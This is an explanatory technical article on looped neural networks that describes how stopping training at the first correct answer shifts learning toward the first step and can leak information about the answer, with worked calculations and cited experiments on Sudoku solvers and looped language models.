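# Stopping an iterative model when its answer is correct: how this training rule can collapse it to a single step

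## Iterative models and the decision to stop

An iterative model is a neural network that applies the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) repeatedly to an internal state before it gives its final answer. An ordinary network passes its input through a fixed series of layers, each with its own weights, so its designers set the amount of computation in advance. An iterative model can vary that amount, so it needs a rule for when to stop. The simplest rule during training is to stop working on an example as soon as the model gets it right. But this rule can produce a network that does all its useful work on the first pass through its loop, a failure called depth collapse.

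### A loop that solves Sudoku

Take a network that solves Sudoku. The input $x$ is the unsolved grid, and the state $z$ is an array of numbers that the network overwrites as it goes:

$$z_t = f(z_{t-1}, x), \qquad a_t = g(z_t)$$

The block $f$ uses the same weights every time it runs. The readout $g$ turns the state into a completed grid $a_t$, and the starting state $z_0$ contains no information about the puzzle. A step is one round of this computation, ending when $g$ can read out an answer. Papers also call steps loops, segments or supervision steps. A single step can involve a lot of computation. In the Tiny Recursive Model, the small puzzle solver from Jolicoeur-Martineau's *Less is More* (2025), one step takes 42 layer evaluations, and the model runs for up to 16 steps.

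Many of the experiments on such models use Sudoku-Extreme, a benchmark introduced in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025). It offers 1,000 training puzzles, hard enough that a good conventional solver has to guess and backtrack 22 times on average, and an answer counts only if every cell matches the unique solution. The model proposes a whole solution at every step and then revises it, rather than filling in one cell at a time as a person would. *Equilibrium Reasoners* (Huang, Geng and Kolter, 2026) shows 32 successive grids from one run of the Tiny Recursive Model. Many entries were right early on, but one cell switched between 2 and 6, with a single 3 at step 8, before the grid settled.

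Looping is attractive because it adds computation without adding weights. Huang and colleagues compared a network of 42 distinct blocks, with 105.6 million weights, to one that ran 2 blocks 21 times, with 5 million. Both performed 42 block evaluations and fitted about 94% of the training puzzles, but the looped network solved 32.6% of unseen puzzles, compared with 2.6% for the network of distinct blocks.

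In 2026 developers loop layers in language models. Nanbeige4.2-3B runs one stack of 22 layers twice, according to the machine-learning writer Raschka, and the Ouro models in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) run theirs four times. Researchers also loop networks to solve puzzles, make predictions from tables of data (*LoopICL*, 2026), simulate environments (*Looped World Models*, 2026), and work out a picture's content before an image generator produces it (*Think Before You Paint*, 2026).

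Looping reduces the storage a model needs but not its running time, because running 22 layers twice takes almost as much computation as running 44 separate layers. Looped layers are also not a perfect substitute for separate ones. The survey *Looped Transformers* (Le, Doan and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison in which a 12-layer block applied twice beat 24 separate layers on mathematical word problems, 34.3 to 29.3, but predicted ordinary text slightly worse.

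### Training every step

Training computes a loss, which measures how far the model's answer is from the correct answer $y$, and then a gradient, which gives the direction to adjust each weight. The obvious way to train an iterative model is to run all the steps, compute a single loss on the last answer, and trace the gradient back through every step. The memory this needs grows with the number of steps.

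Deep supervision breaks the run into pieces by computing a loss on the answer after every step. In the cycle that Wang and colleagues describe, the model runs one step from the state left by the previous step, and the training program compares the new answer with $y$ and immediately updates the weights. The program then detaches the state, so the next step treats it as a plain input and no gradient flows back through it. The next step starts from this state but runs with slightly different weights.

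Every step therefore has the same target, the full solution. The gradient from the ninth loss does not flow back into the third step's computation, so the third step is trained only on the grid it produces immediately. Later steps still benefit from good early work because they start from it, but training does not reward the third step for leaving them a useful half-finished state.

Updating the weights after every step seems to matter more than adding a loss at every step. In runs of 16 steps with gradients cut between steps, Huang and colleagues got 51.8% on Sudoku with a single loss at the end. Adding a loss at every step while updating the weights only once per run lowered this to 47.1%. Updating the weights after each step as well raised it to 74.7%. They attribute the 47.1% result to the losses acting on states that the updated network would no longer pass through.

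Giving every puzzle the same number of steps is easy to program but wasteful, because some puzzles need far fewer than others. Huang and colleagues report that simple cases settle within one to five steps, while the hardest benefit from very long runs. When they gave a trained model a budget of 1,024 steps and let it stop early by a learned rule, it used 58.7 steps on average, and accuracy fell only from 96.1% to 95.3%. Stopping time is only loosely related to difficulty. On 42,023 held-out Sudoku boards, *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026) found that one model's stopping time had a rank correlation of about 0.36 with either the number of blank cells or the number of backtracks. For another model, the correlation was about 0.20.

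A fixed number of steps also wastes training time, because a puzzle that the model has already solved keeps a place in the batch that a new one could use. Jolicoeur-Martineau points out that with a fixed count of 16, the program has to work through each batch 16 times before it moves to the next. In *Think Before You Paint*, training the reasoning network on Sudokus took 72 hours with a fixed number of steps and 26 hours with a learned stopping rule. The speed per step hardly changed, so the saving came from running fewer steps.

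To collect that saving, the program has to handle the examples in a batch separately. A batch is a group of examples that the hardware processes together, and one can picture it as a row of slots. Each weight update moves every slot forward by one step. When the example in a slot halts, the program puts a new example there, with a fresh starting state, and the other slots carry on undisturbed. Wang and colleagues describe this replacement, and the pseudocode of Salvatori, Forasassi and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Recursive Message Passing*, marks the point in the loop where it happens. An invented run with three slots and puzzles A to F shows the effect:

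| Update | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, step 1 | B, step 1, halts | C, step 1 |
| 2 | A, step 2, halts | D, step 1, halts | C, step 2 |
| 3 | E, step 1 | F, step 1 | C, step 3 |
| 4 | E, step 2 | F, step 2, halts | C, step 4 |

In four updates the model trains on six puzzles, whereas with a fixed count of four steps it would have trained on three. A fixed count would have spread the twelve losses evenly over steps one to four, but here six of them fall on first steps, and only puzzle C trains the model on steps three and four. The halting rule therefore also determines which states the model learns from.

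### Halting rules and three uses of the correct answer

A halting rule determines when the model stops iterating on an example. One rule is to run a fixed number of steps. Another uses a halting head, a small trained output that computes a score $q_t$ from the state. The model stops at the first step where the score passes a threshold, or at the maximum $T$ if it never does. The hierarchical and tiny recursive models both have a halting head, an idea that goes back to Adaptive Computation Time, which Alex Graves published in 2016.

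Oracle halting consults the answer key instead:

$$\tau = \min\{\,t \le T : a_t = y\,\}$$

with $\tau = T$ if no answer matches. For Sudoku the run ends at the first step where all 81 cells agree with the stored solution. Since $y$ appears in the rule, the rule works only where somebody already knows the answer, which means in training and on benchmarks. It also tests for a match with the stored answer rather than for validity. The two coincide in Sudoku, where the solution is unique, but not everywhere. Huang and colleagues point out that most mazes in a widely used training set have several shortest paths and only one on file. There a model could find a perfectly good route and oracle halting would keep it running.

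Oracle halting is only one of three uses that papers make of the correct answer around the decision to stop, and the three are easy to mix up:

| Use of the correct answer | What it does | Needs the answer at test time? |
|---|---|---|
| Stops training (oracle halting) | A match between $a_t$ and $y$ ends the run and frees the slot | Yes, if the same rule is to apply; otherwise the model needs another way to stop |
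| Labels a halting head | The head learns to predict whether $a_t$ matches $y$, and its own score makes the decision | No |
| Scores an evaluation | The evaluator compares answers with $y$ after the run | Yes, for the score, but the model never receives it |

For the label, Sghaier, Parviz and Jolicoeur-Martineau (2026), in *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model*, give the loss at one step as

$$L_t = \mathrm{CE}(a_t, y) + \mathrm{BCE}(q_t, \mathbf{1}[a_t = y])$$

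The first term penalises wrong cells, and the second penalises the head's errors in predicting whether the whole grid is correct, with a label of 1 if it is and 0 if not. During training, the run ends when the head's estimated probability of a correct grid exceeds one half. The head can therefore stop on a faulty grid or continue past a correct one, errors that oracle halting rules out by construction. *Adaptive Observation Control for Active Visual Recognition* (2026) likewise uses the correct answer to train a stop head, in an image classifier that takes up to four looks at a picture. The true class supplies the head's training labels, but in use the classifier stops on the learned score alone. The label need not be binary. In the second stage of training Ouro's exit gate, Zhu and colleagues label each step by how much it lowered the loss compared with the previous step, and computing that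 loss also requires the correct next word.

Comparing the model's output at each step with the correct answer shows how much a better stopping rule could gain. *RecurTrace* (2026), which trains a looped model to choose its own depth, reports 54.7% accuracy for the best fixed depth and 56.9% for its learned rule. A rule that always picked a depth with a correct answer, where one exists, would reach 61.0%. This figure is the any-step accuracy, the share of examples that the model answers correctly at one or more steps. Le and colleagues interpret the gap between actual and any-step accuracy as room for better selection, and low any-step accuracy as a sign that the model rarely has the right answer at any depth.

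Such ceilings are also called "oracles". *RecurTrace* has two oracles, the chooser just described and a loss-based one that supplies labels for its halting head, and neither is oracle halting. Sghaier and colleagues use the word for a different ceiling, the share of puzzles that at least one of many randomised attempts solves. A paper's use of the word is therefore not evidence that a model was stopped during training when its answer was correct.

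### Two senses of depth collapse

Depth collapse can mean that the halting rule stops after one step ($\tau = 1$) on practically every example. It can also mean that the network inside the loop gains no accuracy from later steps, even when it runs them.

*RecurTrace* contains a clear case of a halting head collapsing to a single loop while later loops could still correct wrong answers. Two of its comparison methods trained only the halting head, and in all six settings the head stopped after 1.0 loops on average. With a different training signal, the same kind of head ran more loops on about 65 test questions per training run, and about 56 of those went from wrong to right.

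To detect collapse in the second sense, one has to switch off the halting rule. Let $A_t$ be the accuracy when every example is made to give its answer at step $t$. Plotting $A_t$ against $t$ gives the forced-exit curve. The network has collapsed if this curve is flat from the first step on, but not if it rises before levelling off. For Huginn, a looped language model, Le and colleagues quote accuracies on a test of commonsense sentence completion of 58.5% after 8 steps, 64.7% after 16 and 65.2% after 32. Going from 8 to 16 steps therefore added 6.2 percentage points, while going from 16 to 32 added only 0.5.

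A model with a fixed number of steps can collapse in the second sense while appearing to use its full depth, because it still runs all 16 steps even if the last 15 change nothing that matters. Some looped language models may have partly collapsed in this way. *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* (2026) cites a finding by Olszowiec and colleagues that, in most of eight such models, the prediction for the large majority of generated tokens (words or pieces of words) is already final at the first iteration. This finding suggests partial collapse but doesn't establish it, because much of any text is easy to predict, and the minority of tokens that do change could account for most of the benefit of the later iterations.

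A low average number of steps in training also does not show that a model has collapsed. According to Jolicoeur-Martineau, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model averaged fewer than two steps per example on Sudoku-Extreme during training, yet it runs all 16 steps at test time. Wang and colleagues found that versions trained with a limit of 8 steps became more accurate when allowed 16.

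## How stopping at the first correct answer moves training to the first step

Under oracle halting, every puzzle gets a first step, but only the puzzles the model fails on get a second. As the model solves more puzzles in one step, it gets less training on later steps. The size of this effect follows from the definition of the rule. Calculations below without a source are derived in the same way and are not published measurements.

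### Which steps receive training

Let $c_t$ be the chance that the model answers an example correctly at step $t$, given that the example is still running. An example reaches step $t$ only if the model failed on it at every earlier step, and each step that it reaches produces one loss. Suppose that new examples fill the slots as soon as old ones halt, and that the $c_t$ change slowly compared with the length of a run. The share of losses that fall on step $t$ is then

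$$u_t = \frac{\prod_{s<t}(1-c_s)}{\sum_{k=1}^{T}\prod_{s<k}(1-c_s)}$$

The denominator is the mean number of steps per example. Since the numerator equals 1 at the first step, the first step's share is one divided by that mean.

The simplest case is a constant $c$ with a cap of 16 steps. At $c = 0.1$, a thousand puzzles produce 1,000 losses at step 1, 900 at step 2, and still 206 at step 16. At $c = 0.9$, they produce 1,000, 100, 10 and 1 losses at the first four steps, and almost none after that.

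| Chance of solving a running puzzle at each step | Mean steps | Losses at step 1 | Losses after step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 6% | 75% |
| 0.1 | 8.1 | 12% | 58% |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 30% | 24% |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 50% | 6% |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 90% | 0.01% |

Jolicoeur-Martineau trained with batches of 768 examples. At that size, about 444 examples in a batch would be past step 4 at any moment if $c = 0.1$. If $c = 0.9$, one such example would appear about once every 13 updates.

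Assuming a constant $c$ overstates how much training moves to the first step when puzzles differ in difficulty. If a model solves 950 of 1,000 puzzles with $c = 0.9$ and never solves the other 50, the mean is only 1.9 steps, but 32% of the losses fall after step 4 because each unsolved puzzle uses all 16 steps. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model's average of less than two steps on Sudoku-Extreme could therefore still include a good deal of late training. That late training disappears when the model solves the last few per cent of its training puzzles. Not all of it is useful, because in the mazes with several shortest paths, some of the late losses would push the model away from a valid route.

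Some losses change the weights more than others, so a step's share of the losses can differ from its share of the learning. Qasim and Zhang (2025), in *Accelerating Training Speed of Tiny Recursive Models with Curriculum Guided Adaptive Recursion*, measured the size of the gradient at each of 16 steps, about halfway through training on Sudoku-Extreme. It shrank roughly as $e^{-0.357t}$, a 300-fold reduction by the last step. This decay probably doesn't hold for every puzzle. The loss on a correct grid is close to zero, so an average over all puzzles falls as the model solves more of them. Oracle halting leaves only unsolved puzzles in the late steps, and their losses should stay larger. If the decay did hold for every puzzle, it would compound the falling update shares, and late steps would hardly affect the weights.

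In the same work, Qasim and Zhang ran something close to a test of the update shares. They multiplied the loss at step $t$ by $\lambda^{t-1}$, which has the same shape as $u_t$ when $c = 1 - \lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, equivalent to solving half of the running puzzles at each step, the model filled in 72.6% of the cells in its training puzzles correctly but completed only 22.0% of the grids. They attribute this failure to gradients that concentrated on the first steps at the expense of refinement. The model completed 87.3% of the grids with $\lambda = 0.7$, but completion did not rise steadily with $\lambda$, since $\lambda = 0.9$, which is much closer to equal weights, reached only 76.8%. On unseen puzzles, adding the $\lambda = 0.7$ weighting alone lowered accuracy from 85.14% to 78.63% after 30,000 epochs. Such weighting is harsher than oracle halting in one respect, because it also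 discounts the late losses on puzzles that the model still gets wrong.

### The feedback loop

In the table, once $c$ reaches about 0.3, the first step's share of the losses nearly equals $c$. Whenever the model gets better at solving problems in the first step, that step therefore receives a larger share of the training.

Early in training the model solves almost nothing, so the losses spread evenly over the 16 steps. Once the first step starts to solve some puzzles, those puzzles halt and new ones take their slots, starting at step 1. The block's weights then adjust more to inputs with the blank starting state and less to inputs with a half-finished grid. First-step answers improve further, so even fewer puzzles reach the later steps, and the shift continues.

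Even without a halting rule, deep supervision encourages the model to solve the problem in the first step, since every step has the full solution as its target. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, describe the steps of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model as all working towards solving an extremely hard Sudoku in a single step. Oracle halting adds to this effect by giving the first step the most attempts.

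The loop is partly self-limiting, because a puzzle that the model solves confidently at step 1 produces a tiny loss and hardly changes the weights. Most of the remaining gradient comes from puzzles that the model still fails on, and each of those gets a loss at every step until the model solves it. Learning is therefore less concentrated on step 1 than the count of losses is, at least until no failures remain.

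Researchers have observed only parts of this loop. In *Confidence-gated training for efficient early-exit neural networks* (2025), Mokssit, Karrakchou and colleagues attached three classifiers at different depths of an ordinary layered network. In the strict version of their method, a later classifier receives a loss on an example only if every earlier one was wrong or unsure. This is the numerator of $u_t$, with a 0 or 1 for each example instead of a probability. The third classifier's training loss stalled at about 0.80, while the losses of the first two settled at 0.62 to 0.65. Mokssit and colleagues call this "sample starvation". A softer version, which reduced the later losses without removing them, lowered the third classifier's loss to between 0.60 and 0.62.

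Starving the late layers of training did not make the strict version a bad classifier, however. On an airborne image of farmland, it scored 92% on the F1 measure, which combines false alarms and misses, against 88% for a conventional network with fixed loss weights. It also classified 64% of test examples at the first exit. When early layers can classify most examples, neglecting the late ones does little harm. The layers in this network also have their own weights, so the result doesn't show what would change if they shared them.

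The closest published test of the feedback itself comes from language models. In *Think-at-Hard*, Fu, You and colleagues (2025) trained a looped model to take a second pass only on tokens that are hard to predict, using the correct next token to identify them. When a separate, frozen model supplied the first-pass predictions for this decision, the trained model averaged 35.9% on three sets of mathematics problems. When the model in training supplied them, the decisions changed as it learned, and the average fell to 5.5%. Fu and colleagues call this a training collapse and attribute it to a circular dependency, in which the quality of the predictions determines which tokens get a second pass, and that allocation in turn determines the quality of the predictions.

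That result shows that the coupling can ruin training, but not that the work moves into the first pass. Fu and colleagues computed the loss only at the pass where a token stopped, so the first pass received no loss on the tokens it got wrong and could not be corrected on them directly. Under deep supervision, the first step receives a loss on every example, so any damage from the coupling should affect that step last.

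### Small training sets

The halting rule is applied only to training puzzles, and a model can answer those by recognising them, which needs no iteration. The network of 42 distinct blocks described earlier fitted nearly all of its training puzzles but solved very few new ones. Jolicoeur-Martineau lists a more extreme case, a network of 27 million weights that predicts the whole grid in a single pass. Trained on the same small set, it solved 0.0% of unseen Sudoku-Extreme puzzles.

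Memorising thus raises $c_1$ on the training set without reducing the need for depth on new puzzles. Suppose $c = 0.9$ on training puzzles and $c = 0.1$ on new ones. After four steps, nearly two-thirds of the new puzzles would still be unsolved, but the model would have done only one ten-thousandth of its training on later steps.

A small training set also speeds up the loop, because each puzzle comes up again sooner. With 1,000 puzzles, 768 slots and a fixed count of 16 steps, a given puzzle starts a new run about every 21 updates. With a mean of 1.1 steps, it starts one about every 1.4 updates. The model therefore trains on the first step of the same puzzle about 14 times as often, which makes it more likely to memorise the puzzle.

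The standard recipe for Sudoku-Extreme weakens both effects. Jolicoeur-Martineau made 1,000 rearranged copies of each training puzzle, using shuffles that respect the rules of the game, so the model trains on about a million grids. The network is also small, with only two layers. Increasing this to four, with fewer repetitions to keep the computation similar, lowered accuracy on new puzzles from 87.4% to 79.5%, which Jolicoeur-Martineau attributes to overfitting. Qasim and Zhang report that their version of the model solves 87.3% of training puzzles and 86.02% of test puzzles, a gap so small that memorisation cannot have had much effect. The danger is greater when a large network trains on a small set of examples with no known way to rearrange them.

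### No practice at keeping a correct answer

Besides the lack of late steps, oracle halting leaves a second gap in training. Each run ends at the first correct answer, so no loss comes from a step that starts at a solved state, and the model is not trained to leave a correct grid unchanged. Oracle halting is not available in use, so a model that runs a fixed 16 steps will keep running after it reaches the correct answer.

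Results from Fu and colleagues indicate how much damage a step can do on tokens it wasn't trained to handle. They compared their model with a version of Ouro that had trained both passes on every token. Ouro's second pass corrected 8.7% of all predictions and spoiled 2.1%. In their own model, the second pass had trained only on tokens that a reference model got wrong. The first pass was right on 78.7% of tokens, but only 37.0% were right after both passes. Forcing every token through the second pass would therefore have spoiled 41.7% of all predictions, more than half of those that were right. The second pass was not meant to run on easy tokens, and it has a small set of extra weights, which probably made it more specialised than it would have been if the passes had shared all their weights. But a model trained with oracle halting and then run for a fixed number of steps would have much the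 same problem.

In *PAR*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied the gap on a task where the problem's length determines the right number of steps. Five boxes hold five different items. Each move in a list either swaps the contents of two boxes or changes nothing, and the model has to track where each item ends up. They took a language model with half a billion weights and 24 layers, looped the middle eight layers, and trained step $k$ to give the arrangement after the first $k$ moves. A list of $d$ moves got exactly $d$ steps, with no training loss after step $d$. They also rescaled the state after each step to keep its size from drifting.

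The training lists had at most 32 moves. Wang, Hu and colleagues tested on 1,024 lists at each length and counted an answer as correct only if all five boxes were right. Accuracy on lists of 512 moves, 16 times the longest training list, averaged 95.5% over six training runs when the models ran for as many steps as there were moves. It dropped to nearly zero when they ran for a few more steps.

Training on the extra steps did not easily fix the problem. Wang, Hu and colleagues tried adding steps after the last move, at which the model had to repeat the final arrangement. The model stayed accurate at the training lengths, but its accuracy fell below 1% at 512 moves. They suggest that the same block has trouble learning both to update the arrangement and to leave it unchanged, because these demands conflict. Another version, which drew the number of steps at random and also had extra training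 for long inputs, averaged 76.9% accuracy at 512 moves, with large differences between runs.

This evidence applies only partly to oracle halting. The length of the list set the training depth, regardless of whether the answer was correct. Each step also had its own target, so the block learned to carry out the next move and, unsurprisingly, goes wrong when no moves remain. In Sudoku every step has the same target, so a step that turns a grid with one wrong cell into the solution may well leave the solution unchanged, even if it never trained on a solved grid.

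Results from puzzle models partly support this. Ren and Liu found that once the Hierarchical Reasoning Model solved a test puzzle from Sudoku-Extreme, the remaining steps did not change its answer. On very easy puzzles, with one row or even one cell missing, its answer stayed stable only about 75% of the time, and it sometimes overwrote a grid it had already completed correctly. They attribute this to the way gradients stop between steps and the lack of easy puzzles in training, and do not mention the halting rule. Their fix supports this explanation. Adding a copy of each training puzzle with some of the blanks filled in removed the instability and raised accuracy on the hard puzzles from 55.0% to 59.9%.

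The Tiny Recursive Model keeps its answers even better. Sghaier and colleagues ran one on a mixed set of pencil puzzles for far more than the 16 steps used in training. Accuracy rose from 62.6% at 16 steps to 66.0% at 48 and 69.4% at 1,600, and it did not fall on any of the five puzzle types. Some correct answers may have been lost, but more were gained. Both of these puzzle models used a halting head's score to decide when to stop during training, so their training probably included some steps from solved states, which exact oracle halting would exclude.

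A stable state is useful only if the readout can decode it. In *Loop-Count Schedules in Looped Transformers* (2026), language models trained with one fixed number of passes did settle when run for longer, but the extra passes moved the state towards a region that the output layer had not been trained on. Oracle halting similarly leaves the readout untrained on solved states, because it never reads out an answer that follows a correct one.

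### When wider coverage makes up for lost depth

The steps share their weights, so the tenth step can use whatever the first learns about the rules of Sudoku. The argument so far has left this out by treating the steps as if they learned separately. Sharing helps earlier steps too. Training the second pass seems to have improved the first in Fu and colleagues' two-pass model, which averaged 49.6% on nine benchmarks when made to stop after one pass, compared with 47.5% for an ordinary model trained on the same data.

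Sharing a block across steps cannot make the later steps useful. A block that has learned to compute the answer from the puzzle alone, ignoring the state, will give the same answer at every step, so its forced-exit curve will be flat at the first step's accuracy. If the first step solves 90% of training puzzles but only 10% of new ones, running the same computation fifteen more times will not solve the remaining 90% of new puzzles.

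The stronger objection is that early stopping puts the computation it saves to good use, by training on more puzzles. Suppose training computes 16,000 losses. A fixed count of 16 steps covers 1,000 puzzles, and 12,000 of the losses come after step 4. Oracle halting with $c = 0.1$ covers about 1,960 puzzles, and some 9,250 losses still come after step 4. That looks worthwhile, since the number of puzzles almost doubles while late training falls by about a quarter. At $c = 0.5$, training covers 8,000 puzzles, but only 1,000 losses come after step 4. At $c = 0.9$, it covers 14,400 puzzles, and only one or two losses come that late.

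Jolicoeur-Martineau reports direct evidence that covering more puzzles matters. The Tiny Recursive Model generalised significantly worse without early stopping, probably because it spent too long on the same puzzles. For this model, then, seeing more puzzles helped more than practising equally at every depth. Jolicoeur-Martineau doesn't quantify the drop, and the model stopped based on a learned score rather than the answer key, but the two rules should shift training towards early steps in a similar way.

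The update shares suggest why trading depth for coverage worked. Qasim and Zhang's version of the model still failed on 12.7% of its training puzzles at the end of training. Even if it had solved all the others with $c = 0.9$, about half of the losses under oracle halting would have come after step 4. Because of the shuffled copies, a freed slot also usually went to a grid the model had not seen recently. Coverage can make up for lost depth when there are many distinct examples and enough hard ones to keep training the later steps. It stops doing so when the first step can fit nearly the whole training set, because the freed slots then go to puzzles the model already solves in one step, which teach it little about using the later steps.

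Harder examples may come too late if the model has already settled on a one-step solution. Wang, Hu and colleagues tested this in a variant of the box task where each move rotates three items. Models that started from the ordinary pretrained network stayed accurate up to 16 times the training length, the longest the test could measure. A network that already solved every training length in a single pass, then trained in the same way, reached only about 1.4 times the training length. Even with a separate target for each step, it kept its one-pass solution instead of learning to carry out the moves one by one.

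## How the stopping decision tells the model about the answer

Oracle halting gives late steps less training and also changes what they learn. In training, a second step runs only if the first answer was wrong, and a fifth only if the first four were. A network that can detect that it is on a later step can therefore learn to treat this as evidence that its earlier answers were wrong. This is always true in training, but in use the model can continue after a correct answer, so reaching a later step is no longer evidence of an error.

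### The best second prediction

Let $p_k = P(y = k \mid x)$ be the chance that answer $k$ is correct given the input, and let $a$ be the model's first answer. Among the examples that reach the second step, the chances become

$$P(y = k \mid x,\ a_1 \neq y) = \begin{cases} 0 & k = a \\[4pt] \dfrac{p_k}{1 - p_a} & k \neq a \end{cases}$$

Cross-entropy loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the actual frequencies, so with enough data and capacity the second step learns this distribution, which assigns zero probability to the first answer and multiplies the probability of every other candidate by $1/(1-p_a)$. The other candidates stay in the same order, so the best second answer is the one the first step ranked second. If the state records both rejected answers, the best third answer is the one ranked third, and so on.

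The training program gives the network information about the correct answer by calling the block again, even though the answer itself is never an input.

In Sudoku, the puzzle determines the solution, so a perfect solver gains nothing from what the stopping decision reveals. For a network that can't yet solve the puzzle, $p_k$ depends on what the network can work out. Among puzzles that look the same to the network, $k$ is correct in a fraction $p_k$ of them. In next-word prediction, even a perfect model would be uncertain.

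### Two possible answers

Suppose the network can't tell 1,000 examples apart, and the answer is A for 800 of them and B for 200. The first step learns to answer A. Oracle halting stops the 800 examples it gets right, so the 200 that continue all have the answer B. The second step learns to answer B with complete confidence, and its loss falls to zero.

| Condition | Correct |
|---|---|
| Training, within two steps of oracle halting | 100% |
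| Test, one step | 80% |
| Test, two steps | 20% |

In the training log, the model solves every example, taking 1.2 steps on average. But a developer who uses fresh examples to choose a fixed number of steps will choose one, because the second step undoes the first. The model has collapsed to a single useful step, even though its second step computes something quite different from its first.

The example assumes that the network can distinguish the two steps. This is usually easy, because only the first step starts from the same blank state every time. Fu and colleagues even give their second pass some weights of its own.

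A block that ignores the state gives the same answer at every step, so it can't reverse its answer. Oracle halting distorts its training in another way, because a wrong answer produces a loss at every step until the cap. With a cap of two steps, the A examples produce 800 losses and the B examples 400, so the block still answers A, but with 67% confidence instead of 80%. With a cap of 16, the B examples produce 3,200 losses and push the block towards answering B. Once the block answers B, the A examples run for 16 steps and push it back towards A. In this example, no answer is stable when the cap is above four.

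### Second attempts trained on failures

The nearest real case is Fu and colleagues' two-pass language model, whose second pass was trained only on a reference model's mistakes. Running the second pass on every token lowered accuracy from 78.7% to 47.6%, while using the correct answers to decide where to stop raised it to 89.3%. These accuracies fall in the same order as in the example, but the reversal is weaker because there are thousands of possible tokens rather than two, and the reference model's mistakes are not exactly the same as those of the model being trained.

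These figures don't distinguish between two explanations. The model may have learned to move away from the first answer on the second pass, or it may not have been trained to keep a correct one, the gap described in the previous section. Under either explanation, we would expect the second pass to do damage when the first answer is already correct.

Fu and colleagues also measured how much that damage affects whole solutions. They used an oracle to choose which tokens got a second pass, then corrupted some of its choices. With no errors, the model solved 80.0% of 100 mathematics problems. Wrongly stopping 2.8% of tokens lowered this to 78.0%, while wrongly continuing 22.1% of tokens lowered it to 21.6%. In their linear fit, accuracy fell by 2.7 percentage points for each percentage point of tokens wrongly continued, and by 1.4 for each point wrongly stopped.

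A similar selection arises when a language model writes a second attempt. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) collected pairs of attempts at mathematics problems from Gemini 1.5 Flash and trained the model only on pairs in which a wrong first attempt led to a correct second one. The second attempt turned a correct answer into a wrong one on 15.8% of problems before this training and on 19.6% afterwards. Adding pairs in which both attempts were correct cut this figure to 2.2%, but the share of problems on which the second attempt corrected a wrong answer also fell, from 5.4% to 2.6%.

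Another experiment by Kumar and colleagues counts against a simple version of the selection argument. They paired wrong first attempts with correct solutions taken from elsewhere, so every training example again began with a failure. The trained model replaced a correct first attempt with a wrong one on only 3.6% of problems, far fewer than the untrained model. It had learned to make few changes to its first attempt, and often none. The formula above describes the result of unlimited training, and a short round of fine-tuning on a model with strong existing tendencies may produce a different result.

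The second step also does not always learn much from failures. Marchenko, Bezrukov and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, repeated the two-pass method on their own data and found that the loss on the second pass never fell below the loss on the first, and accuracy did not improve. They still find the principle attractive and propose extending it to more steps. The model would run every step on every token, and the training program would apply the loss only at the first step whose prediction was correct, or at the last step if none was. They have not tested this rule. They expect it to give the middle steps too little training signal and suggest introducing depth gradually, but each later step would still train only on tokens that all earlier steps had missed.

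### Guessing through a list

With more than two possible answers, a model can raise its any-step accuracy by guessing a different answer at each step. Suppose $K$ answers are equally likely and the model makes $T$ different guesses, with $T \le K$. One of the guesses is correct with probability $T/K$, even if the model has learned nothing about the inputs. With 16 possible answers and 16 steps, any-step accuracy is 100%, while accuracy at each step is 1/16.

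A model that forgets its earlier guesses and draws afresh each time does worse, but still reaches 64%. This is a special case of a formula in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025). If a perfect checker protects correct answers and each further round corrects a wrong one with probability $r$, accuracy after $t$ rounds is

$$\mathrm{Acc}_t = 1 - (1 - r)^t (1 - \mathrm{Acc}_0)$$

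This approaches 100% for any $r$ above zero, so a rising curve under a perfect checker doesn't show that the model is good at correcting itself.

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 to review and revise its answers for up to two rounds and, following earlier work, used the correct label to stop the loop. Accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test with five options per question. Random guessing among the options not yet rejected could explain most of this gain. Two guesses among the four remaining options would recover half of the 24.2% of questions that the model first got wrong, raising accuracy to 87.9%. When the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer, accuracy fell to 38.1% after one round.

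Guessing can't explain their result on school mathematics problems, where the answer can be any number and accuracy rose from 75.9% to 84.3% with the label. The later attempts found correct answers. But without the label, accuracy fell slightly, to 74.7% after two rounds, so the model could not select the right answers to keep.

The evaluation used the label to decide when to stop these models, which directly inflates the score. The models had not been trained under oracle halting. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) avoids this confusion by reporting both the accuracy of looped models at the best depth for each example and their accuracy under a stopping rule that doesn't use the answer.

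### How much one continuation reveals

If the current answer is correct with probability $p$, learning that it was wrong provides $-\log_2(1-p)$ bits of information. The loss on the correct answer can fall by the same amount, because that answer's probability grows by a factor of $1/(1-p)$. In the two-answer example, the probability of B rises from 20% to 100%, which lowers the loss by 2.32 bits.

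| Chance that the answer was correct | Bits from one continuation | Average bits per example checked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 10% | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 2.32 | 0.46 |
| 99% | 6.64 | 0.07 |

The last column multiplies the bits by the chance that the example continues. This product peaks at 0.53 bits, when the model is correct 63% of the time. It is small at both extremes, because continuing provides almost no information when the model is nearly always wrong and seldom happens when the model is nearly always right.

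For a full Sudoku grid, the stopping decision leaks very little about the answer through much of training. If 50 cells are blank and the model fills each one correctly with probability 0.9, independently of the others, the whole grid is correct only 0.5% of the time. A decision to continue then provides 0.007 bits, compared with the 158 bits needed to specify 50 arbitrary digits from 1 to 9.

The leak grows once the model has narrowed a puzzle down to a few candidate grids. In the Tiny Recursive Model run described earlier, one cell kept switching between 2 and 6. If the rest of the grid is settled and those two digits seem equally likely, having to continue after trying one digit gives the model a full bit of information, which is enough to identify the other as correct. The model could then complete the grid without working out why the wrong digit was impossible.

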